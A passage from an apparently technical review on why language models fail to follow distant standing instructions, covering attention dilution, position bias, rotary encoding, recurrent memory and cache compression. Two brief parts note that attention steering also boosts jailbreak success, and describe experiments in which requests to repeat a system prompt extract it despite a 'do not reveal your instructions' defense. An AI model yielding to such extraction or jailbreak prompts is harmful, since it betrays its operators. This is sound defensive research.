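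InstABoost helped considerably in some groups and not at all in others. When the researchers asked for a definition of art in a sad tone, the model using SpotLight with a target of 40 percent expressed sadness but didn't answer the question. With InstABoost, it still answered even at nearly the highest setting. The jailbreaking result is a warning that more attention strengthens harmful instructions as well as useful ones, since success there presumably means getting an answer that the model's training should have prevented.

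These tasks put the instruction directly before a user's query, and extra attention to it still raised compliance. An improvement from steering therefore can't by itself show that dilution caused the original failure, because steering might have helped just as much with the instruction close by. To show that steering repairs the effect of distance, researchers would have to hold input length constant and find a larger gain for distant instructions than for near ones.

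### Softmax that adjusts to length

Another approach changes the softmax so that attention doesn't flatten as a text grows. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (Nakanishi, 2025) multiplies every attention score by *s* ln *n*, where *n* is the number of tokens available and *s* is a number that each head learns. The gaps between scores then grow at the rate the dilution formula requires.

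If a head gives the euro rule an advantage of 4.6 at the first price, the rule gets 83 percent of the weight. With an ordinary softmax, the same advantage would give it only about 5 percent at the second price. Scalable-Softmax would raise the advantage there to about 7.7, because the logarithm of the length is two-thirds larger, and the rule would get about half the weight.

The logarithm came from an experiment in which Nakanishi let a model with 162 million parameters learn a separate multiplier for every text length. The learned values followed a logarithmic curve. In the main tests, models trained on texts of 1,024 tokens had to recall a seven-digit number linked to a city. With Scalable-Softmax, the model remained fairly accurate in texts about ten times longer than those in training. The standard model failed beyond short lengths, and in texts of 8,000 tokens even its best attention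 heads put almost no weight on the number.

The comparison probably overstates the new method's advantage. Before the tests, Nakanishi changed a setting of the rotary position encoding by a factor of 50 without further training. This hurt the standard model even in short texts, so part of the new method's lead may come from tolerating that change better. *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025) separately found that the new method's rescaling helped models handle longer texts with almost every position encoding it tried, though a good position encoding was still necessary.

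Recall improved much less when Nakanishi put the new softmax into a model that had already finished pretraining than when the model had used it from the start. The recall question also names the city, which gives the model a cue that it doesn't get with a standing rule.

Theorists disagree about how strong the rescaling should be. In *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified model in which too little scaling makes all token vectors collapse toward one direction, while too much stops the tokens from exchanging information. The boundary between the two is at ln *n*. They use this result to justify the length-dependent scaling in Qwen models and in YaRN, a method for extending context windows. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) cites other theories that give the square root of ln *n* instead.

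Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, reconcile these results by counting how many tokens have scores close to the highest one. The right amount of scaling depends on that count, which differs between kinds of text even at the same length, so a multiplier based only on length can't account for it. The multiplier also widens every gap between scores, regardless of which token scores higher. If a pasted rule about dollars scores slightly higher than the euro rule, rescaling shifts even more attention to the dollar rule.

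## What the architecture fixes and what training adds

Models use material from some places in a text better than from others. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known evidence of this position bias. The researchers gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 short passages from Wikipedia, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that passage's position in the list. Accuracy was highest when the passage was at the beginning or end and lowest in between, so a graph of accuracy against position is U-shaped. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy dropped by more than 20 percentage points. With 20 or 30 passages, its lowest accuracy was below the 56.1 percent it reached with no passages.

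Those models are long obsolete, and Tian and colleagues later found that the position of the relevant rows in a 32,000-token table hardly affected some newer ones. But the U-shape started a debate about causes that bears directly on the hypothesis. If the architecture produces position bias, models of the same design should share it however their developers train them, whereas different training should remove a bias that comes from training.

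### A bias that exists before training

According to *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026), a transformer has a U-shaped bias while its weights are random. Queries and keys are then unrelated, so the softmax gives all visible tokens about the same weight. Under the causal mask, the token at position *i* gives itself and each earlier token a weight of about 1/*i*. One layer of this averaging weights all visible positions roughly equally. The second layer averages those averages, which favors early tokens because the first token is included in every average and the last token in only one.

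Residual connections change the result. Each layer adds its output to a token's vector instead of replacing the vector, so some of the last token's own content reaches the top of the network directly. Chowdhury represents a layer as

$$N=(1-\alpha)I+\alpha M,$$

where *M* does the averaging, *I* leaves every token as it is, and α is the share that comes from attention. Applied to a text of four tokens, the formula gives these contributions to the last token's final state, in percent:

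| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of averaging | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Two layers of averaging | 52 | 27 | 15 | 6 |
| Two layers with residual connections, α = 0.5 | 26 | 19 | 16 | 39 |

For a long text and *H* layers of pure averaging, the influence of a token at relative position *x*, which runs from 0 at the beginning to 1 at the end, is

$$\rho_H(x)=\frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}.$$

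The lowest point in the bottom row of the table is right before the last token, not in the middle. In the full theory, too, influence falls all the way from the beginning, and residual connections raise it only for the final token. An untrained transformer therefore gives more weight to a rule at the top of a session than to an equally long one 1,000 tokens back. By the formula, after 24 layers of pure averaging, more than 99.9 percent of the last token's content would come from the first 50 tokens, even with 100,000 tokens after them. Residual connections lower that figure by an amount that depends on α. The greater influence of early tokens fits Xiang's finding that later tokens keep passing on a prompt's influence in untrained networks.

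Chowdhury tested the theory on Qwen2-0.5B, a small 24-layer model, by measuring how much a slight change to each of 2,048 input tokens altered the final state. With random weights, the measured influence followed the predicted order almost perfectly. Removing the rotary position encoding made practically no difference, because rotating a random vector gives another random vector, so the encoding can't favor any distance before training.

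The U-shape remained after training and became deeper. The highest influence was about 100 times the lowest before training and about 1,000 times after it. Training also spread the last token's advantage over the final 10 to 15 percent of the text, creating a broad preference for recent text that wasn't there before, and added spikes at places such as the boundary between two documents. Chowdhury concludes that standard training doesn't overcome the bias.

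Chowdhury cautions that this kind of influence doesn't directly measure retrieval accuracy. A model can read a weak signal correctly if stronger signals don't interfere. Otherwise, it would be hard to explain how newer models find table rows almost equally well wherever they appear, despite a thousandfold difference in influence.

### Counting the routes through the network

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses graph theory to explain the preference for early tokens. In its graph, an arrow runs from each token to itself and to every later token, and information moves along one arrow per layer. In a four-token text with two layers, four routes lead from the first token to the last, but only one leads from the last token to itself. The paper proves that in a network made of attention alone, the last token's context converges on the first token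 as the number of layers grows, whatever the text is about. Sliding-window attention slows this convergence but doesn't prevent it.

They also worked out what happens when every layer penalizes distance, as ALiBi does. If the penalty is *m* per token, the total weight on a token *x* places back after *t* layers is roughly

$$\binom{t+x}{x}e^{-mx}.$$

The first factor counts routes and grows with distance, while the second is the penalty. Their product peaks near $x=t/(e^{m}-1)$, which is about 3,200 tokens back with $t=32$ layers and a penalty of $m=0.01$. Each layer can therefore favor the nearest tokens while the network as a whole favors tokens thousands of places away. The theorem gives the weight only up to a constant factor, so the peak's location is approximate. Still, the result is a good reason not to infer a model's behavior from a single layer's distance penalty. MPT-30B-Instruct,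 one of the models Liu and colleagues tested, uses ALiBi and also did well when the answer was in the first passage.

Unequal numbers of routes also affect over-squashing, the loss of sensitivity when information from a growing text has to pass through one vector of fixed width. As the text grows, each token's effect on the last token's final state tends to shrink, and tokens with few routes are at a disadvantage. Over-squashing underlies the results in *Transformers need glasses!*, including Gemini 1.5's trouble with a zero at the end of a row of ones. It is a real limitation of the architecture, but it is least severe at the top of the text, where people usually put standing rules.

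Trained models don't collapse onto the first token as the attention-only theorem predicts. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, attribute the difference to residual connections. They use the same kind of mixture as Chowdhury, but measure α separately in each layer. In their account, the causal mask pulls influence toward the beginning, while residual connections and any position encoding that favors recent tokens pull it toward the end.

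The researchers compared the predicted influence with the measured influence in ten models of 3 to 176 billion parameters, using three collections of text. They measured error as the average distance, as a fraction of the text's length, that influence would have to move for the prediction to match the measurement. The error was 0.62 when the prediction used attention alone and 0.09 when it included the measured residual connections. In a causal test, they strengthened or weakened the attention branch in six models, and the theory correctly predicted the direction in which the preferences for early and recent tokens would change in all 24 comparisons.

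However, the theory depends on training more than its title suggests. The values of α come from trained models. For models with rotary encoding, the average attention patterns do too, because removing the text's content from the scores would also have removed the position signal. Training therefore helps set the strengths of the opposing forces that the architecture creates. The main tests used texts of only 256 tokens, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the connection to retrieval failures for future work.

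### Whether rotary encoding makes attention fade

Researchers often blame rotary encoding for the decline of attention with distance. The method divides a query and a key into *h* pairs of entries. At distance *m*, the score is

$$S(m)=\sum_{n=0}^{h-1}a_n\cos(m\omega_n+\phi_n),\qquad \omega_n=B^{-n/h}.$$

Here $a_n$ is the length of the query's *n*th pair times the length of the key's *n*th pair, up to a constant factor. $\phi_n$ is the angle between the two pairs before rotation, and *B* is a constant called the base. The first pair turns fastest, by one radian (57 degrees) per token, and each later pair turns more slowly than the one before.

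The idea that rotary encoding makes attention fade with distance comes from Su and colleagues, who introduced the method. If the query and key start out perfectly aligned, every cosine is 1 at distance zero. As the distance grows, the cosines fall out of phase and partly cancel. Su and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the size of the score. *Beyond Sequential Distance* (2026) takes this limit as proof that attention must decay with distance. *RoPE is Dead, Long Live RoPE* (2026) claims only that rotary encoding can cause decay on average.

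A falling upper limit doesn't mean the score must fall as distance grows. The score may start well below the limit, and a query and key that start out misaligned can come into alignment at a greater distance. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) proved in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* that for any query and any chosen distance, some key gets its largest weight at exactly that distance. They also showed that the average score of random queries and keys is zero at every distance, so it doesn't decay.

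Trained queries and keys are neither perfectly aligned nor random, so the effect of distance on scores depends on how training uses the pairs. In Gemma 7B, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues found that the slow pairs are much longer on average, so they can affect the score most. The fast pairs matter mainly in a few heads that attend to a fixed place, such as the previous token. *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads* (2025) reports that, in a controlled comparison, models trained with rotary encoding learned to give the fastest pairs low weights, while models trained without it did not. Training can thus make scores depend much less on distance than the formula might suggest.

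The rotation speeds also depend on the base, which is 500,000 in Llama 3 instead of the classic 10,000. With 64 pairs, the slowest pair has turned only 14 degrees at the second price in the euro example, and the cosine of that angle is 0.97. If a head relied on this pair alone, a score of 10 would fall to 9.7, which reduces a token's weight before normalization by about a quarter. For such a head, the rotation is a minor problem compared with dilution, which under uniform attention would by itself cut the rule's share by a factor of nearly 100 between the two prices.

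Wu, Du and Peng (2026), in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, describe a less orderly failure, which they call semantic reversal. Suppose a head scores the euro rule above a distracting token when both are close. The difference between their scores is also a sum of cosines, so it can turn negative at one distance and positive again at a greater one, although neither token changes. They approximate the fast pairs' contribution as random noise with a standard deviation of $U/\sqrt{2}$, where *U* measures the combined size of those pairs. If the slow pairs give the rule a constant lead of *U*, the order reverses at about 8 percent of distances. Such failures would be scattered over the text instead of increasing steadily with distance, although a longer window makes more pairs count as fast.

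Wu, Du and Peng also prove that, under certain conditions and beyond a certain length, a single comparison between scores can't both keep its order reliably and distinguish neighboring positions. This limits any one head, but a head that attends to a standing rule doesn't have to tell position 31 from position 32, and other heads can do that.

Their repair, which rescaled the fast pairs without any training, raised accuracy by up to 20 points in Qwen3-8B and 25 in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct. These are the best results they observed, so they are weak evidence of the typical gain. Since the models improved with their weights unchanged, at least some of the failures came from how the models compared positions rather than from missing knowledge or skill. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues instead changed the architecture by leaving the slowest pairs unrotated, so that those pairs could match content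 at any distance. This improved models with 2 billion parameters.

With rotary encoding, the architecture sets how far each pair rotates, but the length of the training texts also matters because it determines which angles the model has seen. Li points out that a slow pair may never complete a turn within the training length, so longer texts rotate it to unfamiliar angles. With the classic base and training texts of 4,096 tokens, 18 of 64 pairs never complete a turn.

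### Models that learn a bias from their task

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) tested the effect of training directly in *Lost in the Middle*, which shares its main title with the earlier paper by Liu and colleagues. They trained GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama 3.2-1B from random weights on lists of 64 nouns. In the free recall task, the model had to reproduce the whole list in any order. In the running span task, it had to reproduce only the last one to seven nouns. A third task combined the two.

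Models trained on free recall recalled almost all the nouns but tended to start with the first ones, even though the training answers were shuffled. Models trained on running span favored the end of the list. When trained on both tasks, the two GPT-2 models developed a U-shaped accuracy curve, while Llama 3.2-1B still recalled nearly the whole list but now started from either end. Results were similar when models had to fill in missing symbols in a sequence, a task closer to ordinary language-model training.

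The preference for recent nouns comes from the running-span task, where every answer includes the last noun but only the longest answers include the seventh from the end. The preference for early nouns is harder to explain, because free recall requires every noun equally. Salvatore and colleagues therefore trained two other architectures on free recall. A recurrent network, which also reads from left to right, favored early nouns as well. T5, whose encoder lets every token draw on the whole list, did not. Reading in one direction seems to contribute to the preference for early nouns, even when the task favors no position.

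Attention sinks also have an effect. When the researchers disrupted the layers with strong sinks, the preference for early nouns disappeared and free recall got worse, but running span hardly changed. Disrupting whole layers is a crude intervention, but disrupting attention to other positions did only local damage, so the first token seems to have a special role.

Salvatore and colleagues conclude that position bias comes from the demands of the training task, not from loss of information over long contexts. The nearly perfect recall of Llama 3.2-1B supports this conclusion, since recalling nouns in a different order doesn't mean forgetting them. But the list had only 64 nouns, so the experiment can't rule out that a model loses information over 100,000 tokens. It does establish that the same architecture acquires different biases when trained on different tasks, which is what the weak form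 of the hypothesis requires.

Wu and colleagues found a similar split between architecture and training in small attention-only networks that had to match a final item to one of eight earlier ones. The preference for the beginning came with the causal mask, while a strong preference for the end required suitable training data and a position encoding. When the training data favored no position, deeper networks favored early items. A U-shape appeared only when the correct item in training was always the first or the last. Networks with a causal mask but no position encoding learned to favor the first item but couldn't learn to favor the last.

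### How seldom training covers long distances

A text of *L* tokens contains *L* − *m* pairs of tokens that are *m* places apart, so long distances are always rarer than short ones. Even if every training text filled the window, only a quarter of the pairs would be more than half a window apart, and only 1 percent would be more than nine-tenths of a window apart. Documents shorter than the window add to this imbalance. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, cite figures for SlimPajama, a large collection of web text, in which fewer than 20 percent of the pairs in a 2,048-token window were more than half a window apart.

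In *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* (2024), An and colleagues compared models trained with windows of 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. They measured each model's effective context length, the length it could actually use. Both models reached an effective length of 1,280 tokens after encountering tokens that far apart about 100 billion times. If all the training texts filled their windows, the model with the longer window would reach that count after little more than half as many training tokens. The number of times a model had encountered a distance in training was a better predictor of its ability to use text at that distance than its maximum training length was.

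This would help to explain why the size of an advertised window is a poor guide to performance. Fewer than 5 percent of the token pairs in a full 128,000-token window are at least 100,000 tokens apart. The share rises to 81 percent in a full million-token window, but few documents are that long. Counting pairs also overstates how much useful practice the model gets, because distant tokens are usually unrelated. Most next words are predictable from nearby text, and people must rarely write a passage that obeys a rule stated a novel's length earlier. Developers can create such texts artificially, or they can give rare long-distance examples more weight in training, which is one of several repairs that Mohsin and colleagues list.

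### Is a shorter effective context mathematically necessary?

Mohsin and colleagues go further and call the compression of effective context a mathematical necessity. They give three arguments, each with a formal proof, but none justifies that conclusion.

In their argument from rare practice, Mohsin and colleagues show that a pair of positions that seldom contributes to training produces only small corrections to the model's weights. They infer that attention between the two positions stays close to its random starting point. But a transformer uses the same query and key weights at every position, so practice at short distances also changes those weights, and the proof leaves these changes out. The proof also confuses position with distance, because it assumes that practice becomes rare for tokens late in the window and then draws a conclusion about distant tokens. Under the causal mask,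 only later tokens can attend back to a token, so a token near the end of the window is always close to the later tokens that attend to it. An and colleagues' result is much better evidence that rare practice matters, and it concerns something developers can change.

A second proof, about position encoding, shows that the average of many cosines approaches zero as distance grows if the speeds of rotation are evenly spaced. In rotary encoding, each speed is instead a fixed fraction of the one before, so many pairs are very slow. With Llama 3's base, 30 of 64 pairs turn less than one radian over 1,000 tokens, and 7 still do over 100,000. The average also gives every pair equal weight, whereas Gemma 7B relies mostly on the slow ones. Mohsin and colleagues also claim that the cosine for a rotary pair becomes very small at large distances, but it returns to 1 after every full turn.

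The last argument, attention dilution, is mathematically correct, but it assumes that a relevant token's lead in attention score stays constant however long the text gets. Training can enlarge the lead to some extent, and a length-dependent softmax does so directly. Even a fixed lead is enough over any finite window if it is large enough. The proof therefore shows that a model needs a sufficient lead, but not that it can't achieve one.

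All three pressures are real, and a model will use long texts badly if nothing counteracts them. But a necessary limit would hold however a transformer was trained. In Eliav's test, Gemini Flash still recalled facts from the beginning of a text of about 470,000 tokens, which is hard to reconcile with a strict limit at the lengths in the euro example.

### What training removes

Liu and colleagues found that instruction tuning reduced the accuracy gap between the best and worst positions in MPT-30B from nearly 10 points to about 4, and raised accuracy at every position. In Llama 2, further training reduced the bias slightly in the 13B model and hardly changed it in the 70B model. The shape of the bias also varied with model size. The 7B model favored only the end of the input, while the two larger models favored both the beginning and the end.

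Flan-UL2, a model that encodes its input in both directions, gives a clearer sign that training length matters. With inputs shorter than the 2,048 tokens it had been trained on, its accuracy varied by only 1.9 points between positions. With longer inputs, its accuracy followed a U-shaped curve. The architecture and weights were the same in both cases, so the causal mask can't explain the difference. Longer inputs also contain more distracting passages, but distraction alone should reduce accuracy more evenly across positions.

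The same researchers also tested retrieval from lists of random identifiers, each paired with a value. With 300 pairs and the request at the end, the accuracy of GPT-3.5-Turbo's 16,000-token version fell to 45.6 percent at the worst position in the list. When the request came both before and after the list, accuracy was perfect. The model was the same in both cases, so neither its architecture nor its training had made the middle of the list unreadable. Adding an early request helped here, as it did with Tian and colleagues' table, but it made little difference for questions about Wikipedia passages.

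### From retrieving facts to obeying rules

A standing rule usually has the advantage that the early request had in that test. The euro rule comes before every price, so the model can process each price with the rule already in its context. If an early layer marks a price as something to convert, later layers don't have to retrieve the rule from far back in the text. This could make rules more robust than facts. But a question about a fact gives the model a cue that a standing rule usually lacks. These differences have opposite effects, so a curve measured on facts can't simply be applied to rules.

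The U-shape also describes differences between positions in a text of fixed length, with an advantage for the beginning. In a long conversation, compliance with a rule from the first turn declines as the text after it grows, even though the rule stays at the beginning. The advantage can slow that decline but can't cause it.

Position bias, rather than imitation of earlier replies, may be why the models in *SEQUOR* often had more trouble with added and replacement rules than with rules from turn 1. The preference for the beginning of the text helps rules from turn 1 but not later ones. Training may strengthen this preference for instructions in particular, since Liu and colleagues note that the examples used in instruction tuning commonly begin with the instruction. McMillan found no advantage for a rule on the first line of a configuration file, but the whole file came early in the session,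 so even its last line was near the beginning.

An experiment could test how much of the decline in compliance comes from too little practice. Researchers would fine-tune two copies of one model on the same rules, tasks and correct responses, and add the same neutral text to every example. The text would come between the rule and the task for the first copy, and before the rule for the second. The inputs would be equally long, but only the first copy would practice obeying distant rules. If it then followed new rules from 100,000 tokens away as well as from 1,000, while the second copy declined, the architecture could not have caused the decline. If both declined equally, this kind of practice would not be the remedy, and the case for an architectural limit would be stronger.

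## Memories that must compress: recurrent states, trimmed caches and summaries

A full cache takes a lot of memory, so developers build models with recurrent states, delete entries from the cache, train models to compress text into fewer vectors, or have an agent summarize its own session. Any of these methods can erase the euro rule, as the strong form of the hypothesis describes. The open questions are how often instructions are lost this way and whether distance determines which ones are lost.

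### How much a recurrent state can hold

The simplest recurrent layer only ever adds to its matrix *S*. Gated DeltaNet, a newer design that several hybrid models use, clears some space before it writes:

$$S_t=g_t\left(I-\beta_t k_t^{\top}k_t\right)S_{t-1}+\beta_t k_t^{\top}v_t .$$

Here $g_t$ is the decay gate and $\beta_t$, also between 0 and 1, is the strength of the write. For a key of length 1, the term in brackets removes a fraction $\beta_t$ of what the matrix held under that key. When $\beta_t$ is 1, the new value fully replaces the old one, and when it is 0, the token adds nothing to the matrix.

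For example, a recurrent layer with 16 heads, each with a 128 by 128 matrix of numbers, has a state of 512 kilobytes at 16 bits per number. That is half the size of the state in one recurrent layer of Qwen3.5-4B. An attention layer that stores 4 kilobytes per token fills the same space with 128 tokens. By the second price, 100,000 tokens after the euro rule, the attention layer's cache is about 780 times as large as the recurrent layer's state.

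Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 131,072 takes 17 bits, so the state's 512 kilobytes could encode about 247,000 tokens, more than twice as many as the euro session contains. But the layer stores values under keys, and a head whose keys have 128 entries can have only 128 mutually perpendicular keys. If the head stores more values than that, they have to overlap.

If every later token writes at full strength under a random key, each write removes, on average, 1/128 of the rule's trace. Half of the trace is then gone after 88 tokens, and only 0.04 percent is left at the first price. To keep half of it until the second price, later tokens would have to write with an average strength below 0.001, or under keys almost perpendicular to the rule's. Training determines the gates, strengths and keys, so a network could learn to preserve the rule this way. However, a head that barely writes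 for 100,000 tokens retains almost nothing else.

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved a limit that no training can remove. A recurrent model with |*S*| possible states can produce at most |*S*| different copies, one from each state. There are $D^L$ strings of *L* tokens from a vocabulary of *D*, so on random strings

$$\text{error rate}\;\ge\;1-\frac{|S|}{D^{L}} .$$

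The bound matters only once the text contains more bits than the state, but in practice recurrent models failed on much shorter texts. Jelassi and colleagues compared Mamba, a family of recurrent models, with Pythia transformers trained on the same text. When the prompt contained a phone book of 70 or more entries, the smallest transformer (410 million parameters) looked up numbers more accurately than the largest Mamba (2.8 billion).

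The larger Mamba models had enough bits of memory to store the passages they failed to copy. Shuffling the words of a passage, which makes it harder to compress, hurt both model families but hurt Mamba more. The largest Mamba copied none of the shuffled 300-token passages correctly. These results are direct evidence that such models compress what they read and lose the parts that compress badly.

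### Reading the rule before the text

A phone book is a hard case because the model is told which entry to look up only after reading all of them. Jelassi and colleagues also trained small models to find a short sequence in a string of up to 30 tokens and report what was stored with it. Recurrent models did poorly on longer strings when the sequence to look for came after the string. When it came first, they stayed perfect on longer strings and beat some of the transformers, since they could store the sequence and ignore everything that didn't match it.

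In *Just read twice*, Arora, Timalsina and colleagues (2024) worked out how much memory each order requires. In the problem they studied, a text lists a set *A* and then a set *B*, and the model has to find the elements they share. A model reading from left to right has to store all of *A* before it can check the first element of *B*, so the memory it needs grows with the size of *A* and is lower when the smaller set comes first. Recurrent models that they trained on sets of up to 1,024 elements were more accurate when the smaller set came first, and the advantage tended to be larger in models with smaller states.

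By this argument, the euro rule is best placed at the start, where the model has to store only its 50 tokens and check the next 100,000 against them. If the rule comes after a long contract instead, the task is harder for a recurrent model, because it has to select what to keep from the contract before it reaches the rule that makes prices relevant.

When the question comes after the document, Arora and colleagues suggest giving the model the whole prompt twice, so that it reads the document a second time with the question already in its state. They report an average gain of 11.0 points for 16 recurrent models on six tasks, with prompts of up to about 1,000 tokens before repetition. But judging by the published results, those 16 include two transformers. The 14 recurrent models gained an average of 11.3 points and the two transformers 9.3, so a small state can't be the only reason that repetition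 helps.

In these experiments, the model only needs to remember what to look for. A long session adds file names, figures and further requests, and every write to memory can erode the rule. But Jelassi and colleagues cite earlier work in which recurrent networks easily tracked a small piece of changing information, on a task where transformers failed to generalize. A rule like "prices in euros" is much closer to that kind of information than to a phone book. A recurrent model might therefore hold a simple standing rule quite well, though neither study tests this.

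### Hybrid models

*Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention*, a 2026 paper on a new recurrent layer, describes two ways of combining recurrent layers with attention. One adds a few layers of full attention. The other adds attention over a sliding window of recent tokens, which keeps memory constant however long the text becomes. The choice is critical for a distant rule because the window eventually moves past it. The paper's own hybrid has one attention layer for every five recurrent ones and a window of 2,048 tokens. Its attention layers can still reach the euro rule at the first price. By the second, the rule's keys and values have left the window, and only the recurrent states and whatever later tokens copied from the rule can preserve it.

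*Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that recurrent layers are good at using knowledge and very short contexts, but that recalling input from more than a few hundred tokens back requires attention. It attributes this to recurrent layers learning such recall far more slowly. Similarly, Jelassi and colleagues found that transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the best recurrent models to learn to copy strings of up to 300 tokens. *Physics of Language Models* predicts that even much longer training won't enable recurrent layers to replace attention over more than a few thousand tokens. If so, the effects of architecture and training are hard to separate, because the architecture determines how much training the skill takes.

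A hybrid with full attention could still miss a rule that its attention layers store intact. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that the recurrent layers in hybrids build the query and the attention layers carry out the lookup. A question at the end of a prompt specifies what to look up. A request to summarize supplier prices may not mention an earlier rule about prices, so the recurrent states would need to retain at least a trace of the rule's existence. If compression removes that trace, the query may fail to retrieve the rule.

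A hybrid can do better than a transformer at retrieval from long texts. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) compares a hybrid with Olmo 3, a transformer that is closely comparable apart from its architecture. The hybrid did 14.1 percent better on RULER at 64,000 tokens. This suggests that compressing text into a fixed-size state isn't generally harmful, provided the model keeps some attention. However, RULER's questions specify what to find, so the result may not carry over to standing rules.

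Developers have published little about how they prepare recurrent layers for very long texts. Several hybrids accept up to a million tokens, but *SpectralShift* (2026) notes that their technical reports hardly discuss how the recurrent layers reach such lengths.

### Deleting entries from the cache

Software can also save memory by evicting entries from an ordinary transformer's cache, using a policy to choose which entries to keep within a set budget. Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025) tested five such policies in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*.

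| Policy | Entries it keeps | What decides whether the euro rule survives |
|---|---|---|
| StreamingLLM | The first few tokens and a window of recent ones | Distance, apart from the protected first tokens |
| H2O | Those with the most attention, added up over time | How much attention the rule has received so far |
| TOVA | Those with the highest attention values | How much attention the rule receives when the software trims the cache |
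| SnapKV | Those that the last few tokens attend to most | What the latest text is about |
| K-Norm | Those with the shortest key vectors, which tend to attract attention | The rule's own keys |

Only StreamingLLM removes entries because of their distance. The others estimate importance, and they can easily underestimate that of a standing rule. As Gou points out, entries that have received little attention so far may become critical later. The euro rule isn't relevant to a long passage without prices, so it probably receives little attention there, and its score may be lowest right before the second price.

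To test how cache compression affects instructions, Chen and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B system prompts containing a directive, which was a checkable instruction from IFEval, and a defense, which told the model not to reveal its instructions. They compressed only the system prompt's cache, then gave the model either a task or a request to repeat its instructions.

When the defense came first, the models mostly kept following the directive even after the software had deleted much of the cache, but they increasingly revealed the directive. At the highest levels of compression, they revealed less again because too little text remained for them to repeat. When the directive came first, compliance with it fell quickly instead. The order of the two instructions therefore strongly affected which one a model lost.

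Both instructions were short and adjacent, so distance from the answer can't explain this. The policies tended to delete more of whichever instruction came first. StreamingLLM does so by design, because its window covers the end of the prompt. SnapKV scores entries by the attention they get from the last few tokens, which belong to the second instruction. Several eviction policies therefore tend to delete more of a rule at the top of a session, although that position is a good one for a recurrent model.

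The kind of instruction also mattered. In prompts with several instructions, Llama almost always wrote in the requested language when its cache was nearly complete, but compliance fell quickly as StreamingLLM deleted more of the cache. It also matters which tokens are deleted within an instruction. K-Norm deleted both parts almost evenly and still did badly, apparently because it removed the wrong words.

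Chen and colleagues tried two repairs that leave the total number of deleted entries unchanged. "Fair" eviction deletes the same fraction of each instruction. Whitelisting protects a phrase that a person marks as essential, here the core of the defense. They scored each repair by averaging the gain in compliance with the directive and the reduction in leakage, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Fair eviction improved StreamingLLM by about 0.2 in both models and the other four policies by less than 0.05. Several of those smaller gains were within their margins of error. Whitelisting improved all five policies in Qwen, by 0.07 to 0.17.

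The amount of memory was the same, so these improvements came from better choices about what to keep. Both fixes require someone to mark the instructions in advance, which is much harder in an ongoing conversation than in a fixed system prompt.

Some systems save memory without deleting anything. Gou describes software that moves cache entries to slower storage and fetches them when needed. Gou also describes Quest, a method that keeps the whole cache but reads only the parts likely to matter for the current query. Either method can miss the rule at one token and still read it at the next, which is impossible once the rule has been evicted.

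### Compressing text into learned vectors

Another option is to train a model to compress the text into fewer vectors, often called gist tokens. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UniGist*, compared this approach with eviction on Llama 3.1-8B. They compressed each text before the model saw the question, and in the main results they kept one vector for every four tokens. The last row of the table shows their method, UniGist, and scores are out of 100.

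| Method | Average over six kinds of task | Synthetic recall tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full cache, same additional training as UniGist | 61.4 | 97.4 |
| StreamingLLM | 31.1 | 18.6 |
| SnapKV | 29.1 | 19.8 |
| AutoCompressors | 33.6 | 23.2 |
| Activation Beacon | 51.8 | 61.8 |
| UniGist | 60.4 | 91.3 |

Eviction did badly because the software had to predict the question. Standing rules pose a similar problem because the software must also predict which rules will apply to later text.

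AutoCompressors and Activation Beacon also learn to compress, but they recalled much less than UniGist. Deng and colleagues examined a model of this kind and found that tokens attended little to compressed text from outside their own chunk. The model's predictions were worst at the start of each chunk, where it had little uncompressed text to use. Later in the chunk, it could predict the next word from nearby uncompressed text, so training did little to make it use the compressed text.

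This failure does depend on distance, and Deng and colleagues trace it to the models' training. UniGist trains on sequences of 32,000 tokens without dividing them into chunks, and recovers most of the lost recall. The weak form of the hypothesis predicts this result, although UniGist also changes which tokens can attend to which.

Ye, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Fix the Structural Bottleneck*, found that compression can lose information for a reason unrelated to distance. Each gist token gathers information independently, so many concentrate on the same passages and cover others poorly. Compression methods that made the original text harder for a model to reconstruct also gave worse answers. Ye and colleagues instead use one overall plan to allocate the text across the available vectors, which improved average F1 by up to 18.5 percent. A rule in a poorly covered passage could be lost even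 if it were recent.

In *LatentPress*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a small adapter to merge groups of neighboring tokens into single vectors. An unchanged language model then reads these vectors in place of the text. The table gives scores for answering questions about long documents, with adapters trained on the same kind of questions.

| Model | Full text | 4-fold | 8-fold | 16-fold |
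|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.8 | 49.1 | 43.8 | 37.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.8 | 39.6 | 36.9 | 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 47.9 | 58.0 | 52.2 | 40.3 |

At 4-fold compression, the compressed text gives better results than the full text, probably because only the adapter was trained on the task. At 16-fold, all three models do worse than with the full text.

Xu and colleagues list six ways answers went wrong as compression increased. Examples at 16-fold compression include empty answers, loops that repeat one word, well-formed answers with the wrong fact, and "unanswerable" in reply to questions the model could answer from the full text. At 8-fold they also saw stray markers from the model's reasoning format and answers wrapped in code. Loops were most common at 16-fold.

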